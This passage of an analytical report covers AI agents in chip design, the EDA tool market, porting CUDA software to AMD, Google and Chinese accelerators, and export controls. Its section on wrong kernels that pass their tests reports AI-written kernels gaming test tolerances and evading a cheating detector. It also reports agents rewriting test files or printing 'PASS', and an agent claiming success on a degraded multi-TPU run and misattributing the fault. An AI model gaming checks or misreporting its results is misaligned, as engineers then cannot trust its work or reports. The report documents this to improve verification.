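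The whole chip will have shrunk by less. If the ratio from SK Hynix's project held for Jalapeño, cutting gate area by 10 to 13 per cent would make the chip about 3 to 4 per cent smaller. Even that figure may be too high, because the estimates cover only the two kinds of arithmetic unit. Shrinking the chip by a few per cent is still valuable to a company that plans to buy huge numbers of them.

OpenAI's models also rewrote the RTL for important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor. The blocks improved by up to 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area, although AMD's engineers had already optimised them heavily. OpenAI says this progress took less than five months, when it would normally take about a year. Gains on a future AMD processor were below 10 per cent.

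AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture. That is better evidence than a benchmark, because AMD would bear the cost of a mistake. But AMD isn't neutral, because OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy a very large quantity of its chips.

OpenAI also tested five models on two small open RISC-V cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, in 9,881 scored runs. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at speeding up the existing cores, and on PicoRV32 its average score was about twice that of GPT-6 Astra. All the models scored higher when they wrote a core from a written specification than when they sped up an existing one. OpenAI says this is probably because a new core could leave out features such as performance counters, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. It also says future tests need area limits and timing checks after layout.

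| System | Reported result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai | Power up to 25% lower | Synopsys and its customers |
| Cerebrus | Up to 20% better power, performance and area | Cadence |
| AlphaChip | Wires 6.2% shorter than experts' on Trillium | Google |
| AlphaChip's public code, not pre-trained | Usually worse than older methods and Cadence's placer | Cheng and colleagues |
| OpenAI's models on Jalapeño | Arithmetic units with 10–13% less gate area | OpenAI |
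| OpenAI's models on AMD's graphics processor | Up to 14% better power, performance and area | OpenAI; AMD adopted some changes |

Only one result in the table comes from researchers independent of the system's maker, and it is the least favourable. The others may well be real, but companies choose which projects to publicise, so those results are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer would gain.

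How much time AI saves is even less certain. Advanced chips usually take 18 to 24 months to develop, according to TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved*. Jalapeño's development was remarkably fast if it took nine months, as OpenAI says, but much less so if it took 16, as Shan and colleagues count. They still see the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team. All About Industries' *OpenAI and Broadcom Unveil First Jointly Developed AI Chip* also credits Broadcom's experience and its reuse of existing design blocks.

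OpenAI's models made these gains by changing the circuits, and they used Synopsys's software to check that each new version still worked and to compare its power, speed and area. A Chinese company could use a Chinese model to rewrite RTL in the same way. GPT-4o was already finding improvements in early 2025, and the best Chinese models have since overtaken it. But the company would also need tools accurate enough to identify which changes were worth keeping.

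### Does AI make the tools more valuable or easier to replace?

Agents make commercial design tools more valuable if they use the tools far more than people do. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, described such a case at a Synopsys event. His engineers start "hundreds" of agents to verify the design, fix its timing and reduce its area. Each of these jobs involves running design software, often repeatedly.

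Vendors can charge for the extra runs. If AI multiplies a project's metered licence use by three to five, as Kundojjala and colleagues estimate, a vendor could cut the price of each run by two-thirds to four-fifths and still earn as much. Customers might be willing to pay more in total, since faster design brings their chips to market sooner. Agents also make trustworthy tools more important, because engineers don't have time to inspect thousands of AI-written changes by hand.

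AI could make the tools replaceable by making it easier to switch to a rival's. Krishna and colleagues expect agents to reduce lock-in by learning a rival tool's commands quickly, and agents could also translate the scripts that a company's engineers have written over the years. Agents can also improve the rival tools, as they have with ABC and OpenROAD, which makes switching more attractive.

Usage charges could even drive customers away. A company that pays for every run might let its agents try thousands of ideas on a free tool and use Synopsys only for the best few. This works only if the free tool ranks the ideas in roughly the right order. The work by Zheng and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would, because the placement that looked best early turned out worse at the end. But the strategy becomes more practical as free tools improve.

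A general-purpose agent that can use any vendor's tools makes it easier for customers to leave Synopsys, and GPT-Synopsys looks partly like a response to this threat. A model trained specially on Synopsys's tools would probably do better with them than with Cadence's, which would give customers a new reason to stay. The revenue sharing also gives OpenAI an interest in Synopsys's success, although the companies call each other "preferred" partners, which leaves room for deals with others.

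Synopsys's forecasts fit the view that AI brings it more business. It expects revenue to grow by about 15 per cent, or roughly $1.45 billion, to $11.15 billion in its 2027 financial year, according to Design & Reuse's *Synopsys Details Growth Strategy and Long-term Financial Model at 2026 Investor Day*. Buying Ansys doesn't explain the increase, since Synopsys already owned it throughout the 2026 financial year. Synopsys also plans to charge for its tools and agents through a mix of subscriptions and usage fees, which is consistent with the complement argument.

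But the forecast doesn't separate income from agents, and Synopsys has other reasons to grow. More companies are designing their own AI chips, and Synopsys sells them ready-made blocks as well as software. On the same day, it announced a deal to supply Amazon with such blocks. The forecast is also modest compared with the estimate that AI triples the use of metered licences. If most customers used agents that heavily and paid the old price per run, revenue from tools would be growing much faster than 15 per cent. Either few projects use agents on that scale yet, or Synopsys charges much less for the extra runs.

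One year's growth is good evidence that customers haven't left yet, but it doesn't rule out that they will replace the tools later. Chip companies sign multiyear contracts and avoid changing tools mid-project, so a vendor's revenue could keep rising for some time after its customers start preparing alternatives.

Cadence's and Siemens's products show that both companies, like Synopsys, expect to earn money from agents that run their own software. Cadence sells Cerebrus AI Studio, in which agents manage the layout of several blocks at once. Siemens has a platform called Fuse EDA AI Agent. *Siemens' Nvidia EDA Agent Debuts in Japan* (2026), from the newsletter AsiaAI.FYI, reports that Siemens has connected Fuse to TSMC's advanced packaging process, and describes agents checking designs overnight without supervision. Neither the newsletter's description nor Cadence's claims about its agents'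 speed are independent tests.

Nvidia's AI software is now part of all the major vendors' design tools, according to heise, and Nvidia bought a stake of just over 2 per cent in Synopsys for $2 billion. The deal doesn't oblige Synopsys to buy Nvidia's hardware, but Tom's Hardware says faster tools could appear first on Nvidia's chips, which would worry rivals such as AMD and Intel. This would be worse for Chinese designers, who could license the software but lack the restricted American chips on which it runs best.

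The evidence suggests that AI now makes the leading tools more valuable, at least to customers who can buy them freely. A restricted company can't respond to better commercial tools by buying more of them, so AI is useful to it mainly for improving substitutes. AI can therefore increase Synopsys's sales to unrestricted customers while making restricted Chinese companies less dependent on its tools.

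### Pairing the tools with Chinese models

Synopsys's chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, told Nikkei Asia in October 2026 that the company was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to create design tools like GPT-Synopsys for the Chinese market. 凤凰网's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026) summarises the interview. Subramanian said that chip companies now have to complete a design in less than a year and are working on more designs at once.

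Synopsys has named no Chinese partner, and any product would have to comply with American rules. Subramanian acknowledged this, according to *芯片设计变天！EDA龙头新思科技探索与中国AI实验室合作* (2026), from the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). A Chinese partner also makes practical sense, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China.

The plan suggests that a competitive chip designer may come to need both a licence for the tools and a capable model to run them. The United States has already restricted the tools once, and a government or an AI company could also refuse access to the model. A designer's remaining options depend on which of the two it has.

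| What the designer has | Likely way of working | American companies that could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Synopsys's tools and an American model | GPT-Synopsys or a similar agent | Synopsys or the model's maker |
| Synopsys's tools but no American model | A Chinese model that runs Synopsys's tools | Synopsys |
| An American model but no American tools | An agent that runs free or Chinese tools | The model's maker |
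| Neither | A Chinese model that runs free or Chinese tools | None |

Losing American models would probably hurt Chinese chip designers less than losing American design tools. The best Chinese models are some months behind American ones and improving quickly, and some are free to download, so nobody can revoke access to those. Free design tools are much further behind Synopsys's, and they lack foundry certification, which AI cannot supply. Synopsys's proposed partnership would therefore keep Chinese designers dependent on American tools, which are harder to replace than the models.

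A service like GPT-Synopsys would also make a ban take effect faster. During the 2025 ban, Chinese customers could keep running the software on their own computers. A company that relies on OpenAI's servers for the computing, the model and the licences would lose all three as soon as OpenAI closed its account. Chinese designers have good reason to avoid that risk and would probably insist on running any Chinese version themselves. Designers in other countries may accept hosted tools more readily, which would give Washington new leverage over them.

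The partnership could still weaken American control in the long run. A Chinese laboratory would have to let its model practise on Synopsys's tools, and the model would learn which changes fix a slow path or save power. Much of that knowledge applies to any design tool, so if Synopsys later had to withdraw, the laboratory might be able to adapt the model to Empyrean's software. Synopsys could forbid this in the contract but would have trouble enforcing the ban against a company it could no longer supply.

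## Coding agents move Nvidia software to AMD and Google chips

Evidence from 2026 shows that coding agents can cheaply do much of the work of moving software off Nvidia's chips, but the ported software is often slow and sometimes gives wrong results without any error message. Earlier, weaker evidence came in January, when a Reddit user reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had ported a program's code from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to ROCm, AMD's equivalent, in 30 minutes. Some people called this the end of Nvidia's software advantage. Cheaper porting weakens Nvidia's hold on its customers but does little to weaken US export controls, which also cover AMD's and Google's chips.

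### A chess engine and a weekend port

Claude Code ported part of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that judges positions with a neural network, from Nvidia's CUDA to AMD's ROCm. The ported part runs the network on a graphics chip. The agent's user said the only problem was a difference in data layout, Zuhair reports in *The “Famous” Claude Code Has Managed to Port NVIDIA’s CUDA Backend*. ROCm imitates much of CUDA, so a good deal of such a port consists of replacing names.

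When the user, johnnytshi, submitted the code to the project, a reviewer replied that an automated conversion of a newer version already existed. The reviewer had stopped fixing bugs in that conversion because another way of running the engine on AMD chips was much faster, and guessed that most of the kernels would need tuning for AMD. The agent had quickly produced a translation that worked, but it was probably slower than the software AMD users already had. The port also didn't involve training, data-centre accelerators or communication between chips.

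Anthropic's own port was more ambitious. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, described using Claude over a weekend to get the software that serves Claude running on AMD hardware. It gives no figures for the port's speed or accuracy. The hardware was probably AMD's MI355X, which Anthropic already uses, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also runs Claude on Google's and Amazon's chips, so its code was probably less tied to CUDA than most companies'.

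On 22 July, AMD (2026) announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450-series chips, the first of them in the first half of 2027. The two companies will also use Claude to speed up AMD's software development and optimise workloads for AMD's chips. An order this large is better evidence than a demonstration, because Anthropic would lose a lot of money if its models ran badly on the chips.

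But Anthropic also has a financial reason to buy from AMD, which will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta even better terms. Shan and colleagues calculate that AMD's stock deals with the two companies could refund about 105 per cent of what they pay for the chips, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600. Customers may accept worse software in return for such terms.

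### The five steps of a port

A developer who leaves Nvidia may have to do up to five kinds of work, and they generally get harder down the list.

1. Framework code: A model written entirely in PyTorch often needs no changes, because PyTorch already calls the right library for each chip. AMD presents this as the first of three routes to ROCm, followed by swapping a few libraries and converting kernels.
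2. Mechanical translation: AMD's HIPIFY tool converts CUDA code into HIP, AMD's close imitation of CUDA. For example, it changes the command "cudaMalloc", which reserves memory, to "hipMalloc". One version of the tool analyses the code as a compiler would, and a simpler one matches text.
3. Rewriting kernels: Some kernels rely on details of Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre chips up to the MI355X use groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes 32 can give wrong answers.
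4. Tuning: A correct kernel may still need new tile sizes and a new copying order before it runs fast.
5. Communication between chips: Large models run on many chips at once. The software has to divide the work and combine the results without changing the answer.

HIPIFY works without AI. In a test AMD (2026) describes, it preserved up to 81 per cent of a 659-line CUDA program, leaving about 125 lines. An agent can fix those lines and diagnose compile errors, which is roughly what Claude Code did for the chess engine. Agents would change the market more if they could handle the last three steps, which have traditionally taken specialists weeks.

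### Rewriting and tuning kernels

AMD has tested agents on kernels for its MI300X chip. *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested eight combinations of agent and model on 196 tasks, with an hour for each. The agents could compile, test and time their code as they worked. A separate program then checked the kernels, timed them against the originals, and tried them on data sizes the agents hadn't seen, such as tables whose width is a prime number.

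| Task | Number | Correct on known sizes | Typical speedup | Still correct on new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a HIP kernel | 24 | 96–100% | 1.3–3.3 times | 94–100% |
| Speed up a Triton kernel | 148 | 98–100% | 1.0–1.3 times | 91–99% |
| Write a HIP kernel from PyTorch code | 24 | 69–100% | 2.2–4.6 times | 60–90% |

The ranges run from the worst combination of agent and model to the best. The speedups are geometric means over correct kernels, so a few very large speedups affect them less than they would an ordinary average. The last column leaves out sizes that the original code couldn't handle either.

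None of the tasks is a port from CUDA. The closest is writing a HIP kernel from PyTorch code, where the agents were least reliable because they often wrote code that worked only for the input sizes they were given. The speedups on this task also look large partly because they are measured against PyTorch's slow default mode. The original HIP kernels were also easy to improve, because a language model wrote them and people then reviewed them. Most of the Triton kernels came from vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, so their small gains better indicate how much agents can improve code that people already depend on.

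A second test in July supports the same conclusion. Younesian and colleagues included four tasks from rocPRIM, a library that AMD has already tuned heavily, and average speedups on these ranged from 0.95 to 1.20 times. On 20 HIP kernels, AMD's specialised agent GEAKv3 achieved an average speedup of 9.04 times, against 6.08 for Claude Code with the same model. Their median speedups were almost identical, at 3.03 and 3.05, so a few kernels account for GEAKv3's higher average. Newer models have since replaced all those in both tests and would probably do better.

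Other tests have produced much worse results. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), which used six types of Nvidia chip, the best of five methods wrote correct kernels for only 30.7 per cent of the tasks. The tests differ in tasks, models and tools, so it's hard to say which difference matters most, but they show that the reported success rate depends heavily on what the agent has to write.

*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from real workloads on AMD chips. All six solved the nine easiest operations at every size. On average, they passed 45 per cent of the tests for attention, a central operation in language models, and 22 per cent for a low-precision operation that newer models use. Three of the six, all Chinese, often got a correct answer by calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel. That is a sensible way to port software, but only if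 the library has the right function.

Missing functions are a serious problem for Meta, whose advertising models run on Nvidia chips, AMD chips and its own MTIA accelerators. If even one operation has no kernel for MTIA, Meta may have to run part of the model on separate servers, which adds delay. *KernelEvolve* (2025, revised July 2026), a Meta paper, describes an agent that writes these kernels. The agent generates many versions, measures each on the chip, and builds on the most promising. Meta says this takes hours, while an expert would need two to eight weeks. The agent produced correct kernels for 160 PyTorch operations on all three kinds of chip.

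Meta compared the agent's kernels for one operation, a convolution that condenses a user's history, with PyTorch's standard method and a faster workaround that engineers often use.

| Chip | Speed relative to the standard method | Speed relative to the workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2.30 times | 1.62 times |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.77 times | 1.35 times |
| AMD MI350 | 2.54 times | 1.06 times |
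| AMD MI300 | 1.75 times | 1.25 times |
| Meta MTIA v3 | Over 6 times | 4.71 times |

The gain was largest on MTIA, Meta's own chip, which has the least mature libraries. A common objection to such agents, reported in The Next Web, is that chip software is a niche field with few public examples to learn from. MTIA is an extreme case, because its documentation is private and wasn't in the models' training data. The agent still succeeded when Meta supplied the documentation as it worked, and any chip company could do the same.

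But the agent's speedup over the workaround was larger on Nvidia's hardware than on AMD's, so it didn't help AMD catch up on this operation. The kernels are also narrowly specialised. On one size that Meta hadn't asked for, the H100 kernel ran at about half the workaround's speed. Meta therefore keeps the ordinary library as a fallback and uses the agent's kernel only where it is faster.

### Wrong kernels that pass their tests

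The agents that rewrote the ABC synthesis program had a checker that could prove two circuits equivalent. Kernel developers can usually only run the old and new versions on some inputs and compare the outputs. Chips also round numbers differently, so the test has to tolerate small errors, and an incorrect kernel can pass if its errors stay within that tolerance.

KernelBench, a popular set of 250 tasks, accepts any output within 0.0001 of the right answer at standard precision. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) points out that in one KernelBench task the largest correct value is about 0.000004. A kernel that returns only zeros would therefore pass. Two AI-written kernels exploited this tolerance, and KernelBench's cheating detector missed them because it checks for forbidden library calls and they made none.

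A kernel can also pass a test at one input size but fail at others. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested nine kernels with typical mistakes planted in them and 15 correct kernels. All nine faulty kernels passed the usual kind of test. Sarkar then varied the input sizes and number formats, tightened the tolerances, and compared the outputs with a more precise calculation. This caught all nine and rejected none of the correct kernels.

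One of the mistakes was in softmax, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. A kernel processes the list in blocks of fixed length and fills any empty places. The filler should be minus infinity, whose exponential is 0, but the faulty kernel used 0, whose exponential is 1. If a list of three zeros goes into a block of four, each number should get a probability of 1/3, but the faulty kernel gives 1/4. The error disappears when the list fills the block exactly, so the kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen sizes and none of 10 with regular sizes.

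Sarkar's result shows that the usual tests wouldn't catch such mistakes, and that better tests take few resources. Sarkar wrote the faulty kernels, so we can't tell from them how often agents make these mistakes. AgentKernelArena gives some idea of the frequency, since 10 to 40 per cent of the kernels that agents wrote from PyTorch code failed on its new sizes.

AMD has also had to guard against cheating. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's software for GEAK now discards any changes the agent makes to the test files, so that it can't pass by rewriting the correct answers. Another AMD program looks for agents that simply print "PASS". This supports Bing Xu's view that verification is the main bottleneck, although much of the checking can be automated.

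### Moving whole projects to Google's chips

A real port involves much more than kernels. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (*From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, 2026) had Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, move ten PyTorch research projects from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs. They chose the projects from a pool of 148, favoured ones small enough to run on a single chip, and left out famous ones whose TPU versions might have been in the model's training data. They compared the results with those from the original code on an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre chip.

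Eight of the ten ports preserved the original result. In three of those eight, the original code did not reproduce its paper's claim on the Nvidia chip, and neither did the TPU version. A ninth port ran to the end but did worse than the method it was supposed to beat, and the tenth never finished. Three ports were faster and cheaper to run than the originals.

Success usually took several tries. Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures produced no error message. The most common cause was PyTorch/XLA, the software that connects PyTorch to TPUs. It collects a series of operations and compiles them together before running them. If the data changes size from one step to the next, PyTorch/XLA may recompile everything each time, and training can become tens of times slower while appearing to work normally.

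The agent's tokens cost between $2 and $23 per project, and the median port took the agent just under two hours. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average, sometimes only to approve a long run or fix a machine. A training run on the TPU cost from 0.47 to 3.6 times as much as one on the L4. For a company that trains a model many times, this ratio matters far more than the price of the port.

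The running cost depended partly on Google's software. In October 2026, Google and Meta released TorchTPU, a successor to PyTorch/XLA that runs operations one by one by default. Sun and colleagues used both versions to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model. With TorchTPU, training was 1.86 times faster than on the L4 and 25 per cent cheaper. The agent had to write only 28 lines of working code, so better software from the chip maker can make the agent's job much easier. Accuracy was 81.23 per cent, compared with 81.39 on the L4, which narrowly failed the study's test, though the gap is small enough to be chance.

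### Many chips at once

The most worrying failure came when the researchers moved from one TPU to four. They were fine-tuning a language model with a method called LoRA+, which reached 86.53 per cent accuracy on the Nvidia chip and 86.54 per cent on one TPU. On four TPUs, the program finished without errors and the agent reported success, but accuracy was 84.89 per cent, lower than with the older method that LoRA+ was meant to improve on.

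The likely cause was gradient clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the model. If *g* is the calculated change and the limit is 1, then:

clip(g) = g × min(1, 1/|g|)

The Nvidia chip calculated the change to the model from all 32 examples in a step and clipped it once. The four TPUs each clipped the change from their own eight examples, then averaged the results. Suppose the clipping limit is 1 and the four groups of examples produce changes of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, which needs no clipping. If each chip clips first, the changes become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25, so the step changes the model a quarter as much.

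The fault was in an old version of a library that the agent hadn't written. When the researchers asked about the lower accuracy, the agent attributed it to the TPU's less precise arithmetic, but the single TPU used the same arithmetic without losing accuracy. The agent might have noticed the fault sooner if the researchers had required it to compare early results with the Nvidia run, as they did in the main study. In the nine projects that finished in the main study, the agent never overstated its success.

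Serving a large model to users also takes many chips. Companies often use one group of chips to process the prompt and another to generate the answer. They also spread the model's "experts", parts that each handle some of the text, over dozens of chips. Shan and colleagues found that these techniques worked on their own on AMD's chips but often failed when combined. With one combination, a model scored close to zero on a school maths test, but it scored over 95 per cent without one of the techniques. AMD fixed that bug, but in July another bug still cut a model's score from about 94 to 80 per cent when it handled 64 requests at once.

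These bugs were in AMD's software, so even a perfect port would have had them. Agents can help fix them. Shan and colleagues, with a team of about two and a half engineers, use agents to get new models running on AMD and Nvidia chips and to repair the open-source programs that serve those models. They say the team couldn't have worked this fast three to six months earlier. People still guide the agents, and every agent needs chips to test its code on.

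### What Nvidia gains from agents

Nvidia can use the same agents as its rivals, and The Next Web reports that it already uses them to develop CUDA faster. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), agents wrote kernels for Nvidia chips that were substantially faster than those in FlashInfer, a specialised library for language models. People wrote none of the code but redirected agents that got stuck. *SOL-ExecBench*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, scores agents on 235 CUDA problems by how close their kernels come to the hardware's limits, so agents still have a target after beating every existing kernel.

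Nvidia also has more chips for agents to test on. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD's engineers have less than a tenth of the stable computing capacity that Nvidia's have for internal development. This gap matters more now that one engineer may run dozens of agents. If agents make code easier to write, testing capacity could determine whose software improves faster, which would favor Nvidia.

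New techniques tend to reach Nvidia's chips first. Since early 2024, open software for CUDA has combined the use of separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers with spreading a model's experts across many chips. AMD's first public instructions for combining these techniques appeared in January 2026. Nvidia says that spreading the experts widely can more than double each chip's output. A customer who ports today's software to AMD could therefore still be behind when the next technique arrives, although agents will probably make the delay shorter than two years.

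New hardware creates more porting work. The MI455X chips that Anthropic plans to use have a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so some of the low-level code from Brown's weekend port will need replacing. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, is much closer to its predecessor. *KernelShift* (2026) tested agents on Arm processors and found that their kernels matched or beat expert ones for established instructions, but that the agents struggled with a new extension that required a different way of programming. However, the MI455X runs threads in groups of 32 and moves data in much the same way as Nvidia's earlier Hopper chips, which should make CUDA code easier to adapt.

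Agents may still help AMD more than Nvidia, because AMD's software has more faults that are easy to fix. Shan and colleagues, who once thought AMD had no chance of catching Nvidia in AI chips, now think it has a great chance if it can solve its shortage of test chips and its manufacturing problems. They attribute AMD's better prospects to improved management and engineering as well as agents.

### Why export controls are unaffected

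If Anthropic can move its models to AMD in weeks, it can demand a lower price from Nvidia even if it never moves them. Marshall Choy of the chip startup Rebellions told The Next Web that for running finished models, CUDA "is no longer a factor". Choy sells a rival chip, and the problems with large AMD systems suggest that his claim is too strong. But CUDA is clearly becoming less important, which is good for companies that are free to choose among American suppliers.

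A company under US export controls doesn't have that choice. The rules don't single out Nvidia. They measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers. Since October 2023, the main threshold for requiring a licence to export a chip to China has been 4,800. The MI455X can do 20,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

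TPP = 20,000 × 8 = 160,000

That is 33 times the threshold, and higher than the 140,000 for Nvidia's Rubin. Google's leading TPUs also exceed the threshold, though Google mostly rents them out instead of selling them. A Chinese laboratory whose agents had ported all its software to AMD would still need a licence to buy AMD's chips. Porting would only help it make better use of AMD or Google chips it already had or could rent.

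Switching between these suppliers doesn't avoid the physical chokepoints either. TSMC makes AMD's MI455X as well as Nvidia's chips, and both depend on scarce high-bandwidth memory.

Such controls can't restrict the software. Most of ROCm is open source, and Shan and colleagues report that engineers in China, many of them in Shanghai, built several of its most important parts. Chinese companies therefore have the code and the skills to program AMD's chips, but the United States can still withhold the chips. Porting agents could weaken export controls more if they worked equally well on chips that the United States can't withhold, especially Huawei's.

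## AI-written software for Huawei and other Chinese chips

AI agents can now write working code for Huawei's Ascend chips and several other Chinese accelerators, but the code is often slow, and engineers still do much of the work of getting large models to run. Porting code to Chinese chips matters more for export controls than porting it to AMD's or Google's, because the United States can't stop a Chinese company from buying chips from Huawei. Better software makes those chips more useful, though it can't increase their number.

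### Why Ascend is harder to program

An Ascend chip has cube units for matrix multiplication, vector units for most other arithmetic, and separate channels that move data between several levels of memory. Programmers control these through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. They decide how to cut the data into tiles, which memory holds each tile, and when each unit starts work. A fast kernel copies in the next tile while the cube units multiply the current one, and the code has to make each unit wait until its data has arrived. Careful use of memory also makes code faster on Nvidia's chips, but their caches and schedulers do more of this work automatically.

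*CANNBOT-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper, explains that an Ascend kernel has two parts. One runs on the server's ordinary processor and determines how to divide the data, while the other runs on the Ascend chip and does the calculation. The kernel is fast only if the two parts fit together, so an agent that changes one often has to change the other.

Small details of the data also affect how fast Ascend chips run. According to *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), Ascend moves a row of data at full speed only if the row's length is a multiple of 512 bytes. A row of 1,024 half-precision numbers meets this condition because it takes up 2,048 bytes, or four times 512, but a row of 1,009 takes up 2,018 bytes, so the chip has to break the transfer into slower pieces.

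Language models have seen little AscendC, the language for writing kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, because it rarely appears in public code, whereas CUDA is common there. Pan and colleagues cite tests in which models, given one attempt at each kernel, got at most 2.1 per cent right in AscendC, compared with 44.2 to 52.6 per cent in CUDA. Much of this gap is probably due to the shortage of AscendC examples, which agents can partly make up for by running their code on a chip and learning from the errors.

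### The same tasks on six kinds of chip

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on an Nvidia A100 and five other accelerators. Three are from the Chinese companies Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two are anonymous because of confidentiality agreements. None of the three named chips is a Huawei Ascend. On each chip, the agents had to write kernels for the same 110 PyTorch functions, with 30 minutes for each function. They wrote in Triton, which has a compiler for all six chips, so any differences in results between chips come from the chips and their software rather than the language.

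A kernel counted as correct only if it passed every test, which for softmax meant 18 combinations of data size, number format and direction. The table shows two of the 15 combinations of method and model tested on all six chips. In one, AutoKernel, an agent specialised in kernels, ran the Chinese model GLM-5.0. In the other, Claude Code, a general coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.6.

| Chip | AutoKernel: correct | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed relative to the chip's own PyTorch kernels | Claude Code: tokens for all tasks |
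|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 87% | 92% | 0.86 times | 84 million |
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | 56% | 93% | 0.80 times | 128 million |
| Hygon BW series | 64% | 88% | 0.87 times | 107 million |
| Iluvatar CoreX BI-V150 | 25% | 83% | 0.83 times | 123 million |
| Anonymous chip A | 53% | 89% | 0.18 times | 173 million |
| Anonymous chip B | 59% | 96% | 0.89 times | 111 million |

AutoKernel's fall from 87 to 25 per cent is large, but the model matters as much as the chip. On Iluvatar's chip, Claude Code got 83 per cent right with Opus 4.6, 37 per cent with GLM-5.0 and 23 per cent with the small Chinese model Qwen3.5-27b. With MiniMax M-2.5, another Chinese model, it got 69 per cent right on both Iluvatar's chip and Nvidia's. The loss of accuracy from leaving Nvidia therefore depends on the model, and a stronger one can remove most of it.

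Some of the failures came from the chip makers' software. Moore Threads' compiler repeatedly rejected code that mixed 32-bit and 64-bit integers. On Iluvatar's chip, at least ten of the 110 tasks ran into missing functions, language features or number formats, and the compiler sometimes hung or crashed. A task also counted as failed if the chip's version of PyTorch lacked the function that the new kernel was supposed to match. The chip makers could fix all these problems, and agents could probably help.

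Working kernels cost more to produce on the other chips. Claude Code used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens as on Nvidia's chip and took 15 to 18 hours instead of nine. AutoKernel needed 1.2 million tokens per correct kernel on Nvidia's chip and 5.4 million on Iluvatar's. The expense is still small compared with an engineer's salary. The entire study, including a larger set of tests on Nvidia's chip, cost about $20,000 in model fees.

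The speeds in the table are harder to interpret because each is measured against that chip's existing kernels. A score of 0.18 could mean that the agent wrote poor code, that the chip's Triton compiler is weak, or that the existing kernels are excellent. AutoKernel's correct kernels ran at about the same speed as the existing ones on every chip except the first anonymous one, where they ran at 0.82 times the speed.

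The study is a limited guide for a Chinese buyer, partly because most of its 110 functions are basic ones that the chip makers already supply. Specialised kernels from the serving program vLLM are a better test of what a port needs, and on those Claude Code's success rate fell from 92 to 68 per cent, even on Nvidia's chip. But newer models have surpassed all those in the study, so its success rates are probably too low for today's agents.

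### Supplying the missing experience

Researchers have tried several ways to compensate for the shortage of Ascend code, and Gao and colleagues summarise three. AscendKernelGen trained a model on worked examples of reasoning about Ascend kernels, then used reinforcement learning with feedback from real chips. On mid-level tasks, the share with at least one compiling kernel in ten attempts rose from 0 to 95.5 per cent. However, a kernel that compiles can still give wrong answers. Many of the tasks also used a single input size, so a kernel that worked only at that size could pass.

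EvoKernel leaves the model unchanged and gives it a memory of which earlier approaches were useful. On an Ascend version of the KernelBench tasks, it raised the share of correct kernels from 11 to 83 per cent. AscendOptimizer tries to speed up kernels that already work. It made 127 operations from Huawei's own code 1.19 times faster on average, similar to the speedup agents achieved on code that AMD had already tuned.

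These three projects used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be ranked. Huawei's researchers built CANN Bench to give Ascend agents a common test. It has 53 operations at four levels of difficulty, from simple functions to complex fused kernels, which combine the work of several programs into one. Each operation comes with 20 public test cases, and Huawei keeps another 80 secret so that agents can't tailor their code to them.

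### A worked score

Most kernel tests report how much faster the new code is than existing code. That measure ages badly, since the speedup shrinks whenever Huawei improves its library. CANN Bench also uses the shortest time that the chip could possibly take. Six kinds of unit on an Ascend chip can work at once, so the busiest one determines how long the kernel runs:

shortest time = the smallest value, over all possible designs, of the busiest unit's work ÷ its peak speed

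This limit assumes that every unit runs at full speed and never waits for another. In 63 per cent of the test cases the busiest unit is one that moves data, which is why control of memory matters so much. The speed score then compares the new kernel's time, *K*, with the time of the existing kernel, *B*, and the limit, *L*:

speed score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

Suppose the existing kernel takes 100 microseconds, the limit is 40 and an agent's kernel takes 60. The existing kernel is 60 microseconds above the limit and the agent's is 20 above it, so the score is 60 / (20 + 60) = 0.75. A kernel that only matched the existing one would score 0.5, and one that reached the limit would score 1.

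The total is out of 100, with 20 points for compiling, 30 for correct answers and up to 50 for speed. The agent's kernel would get 20 + 30 + 37.5 = 87.5 if it passed every case at that speed. If it failed two of the 20 cases, it would lose a tenth of its points for correctness and speed, leaving 80.75. A correct kernel that was no faster than Huawei's would get 75.

### KOPE, CUDA-Agent and CAKE

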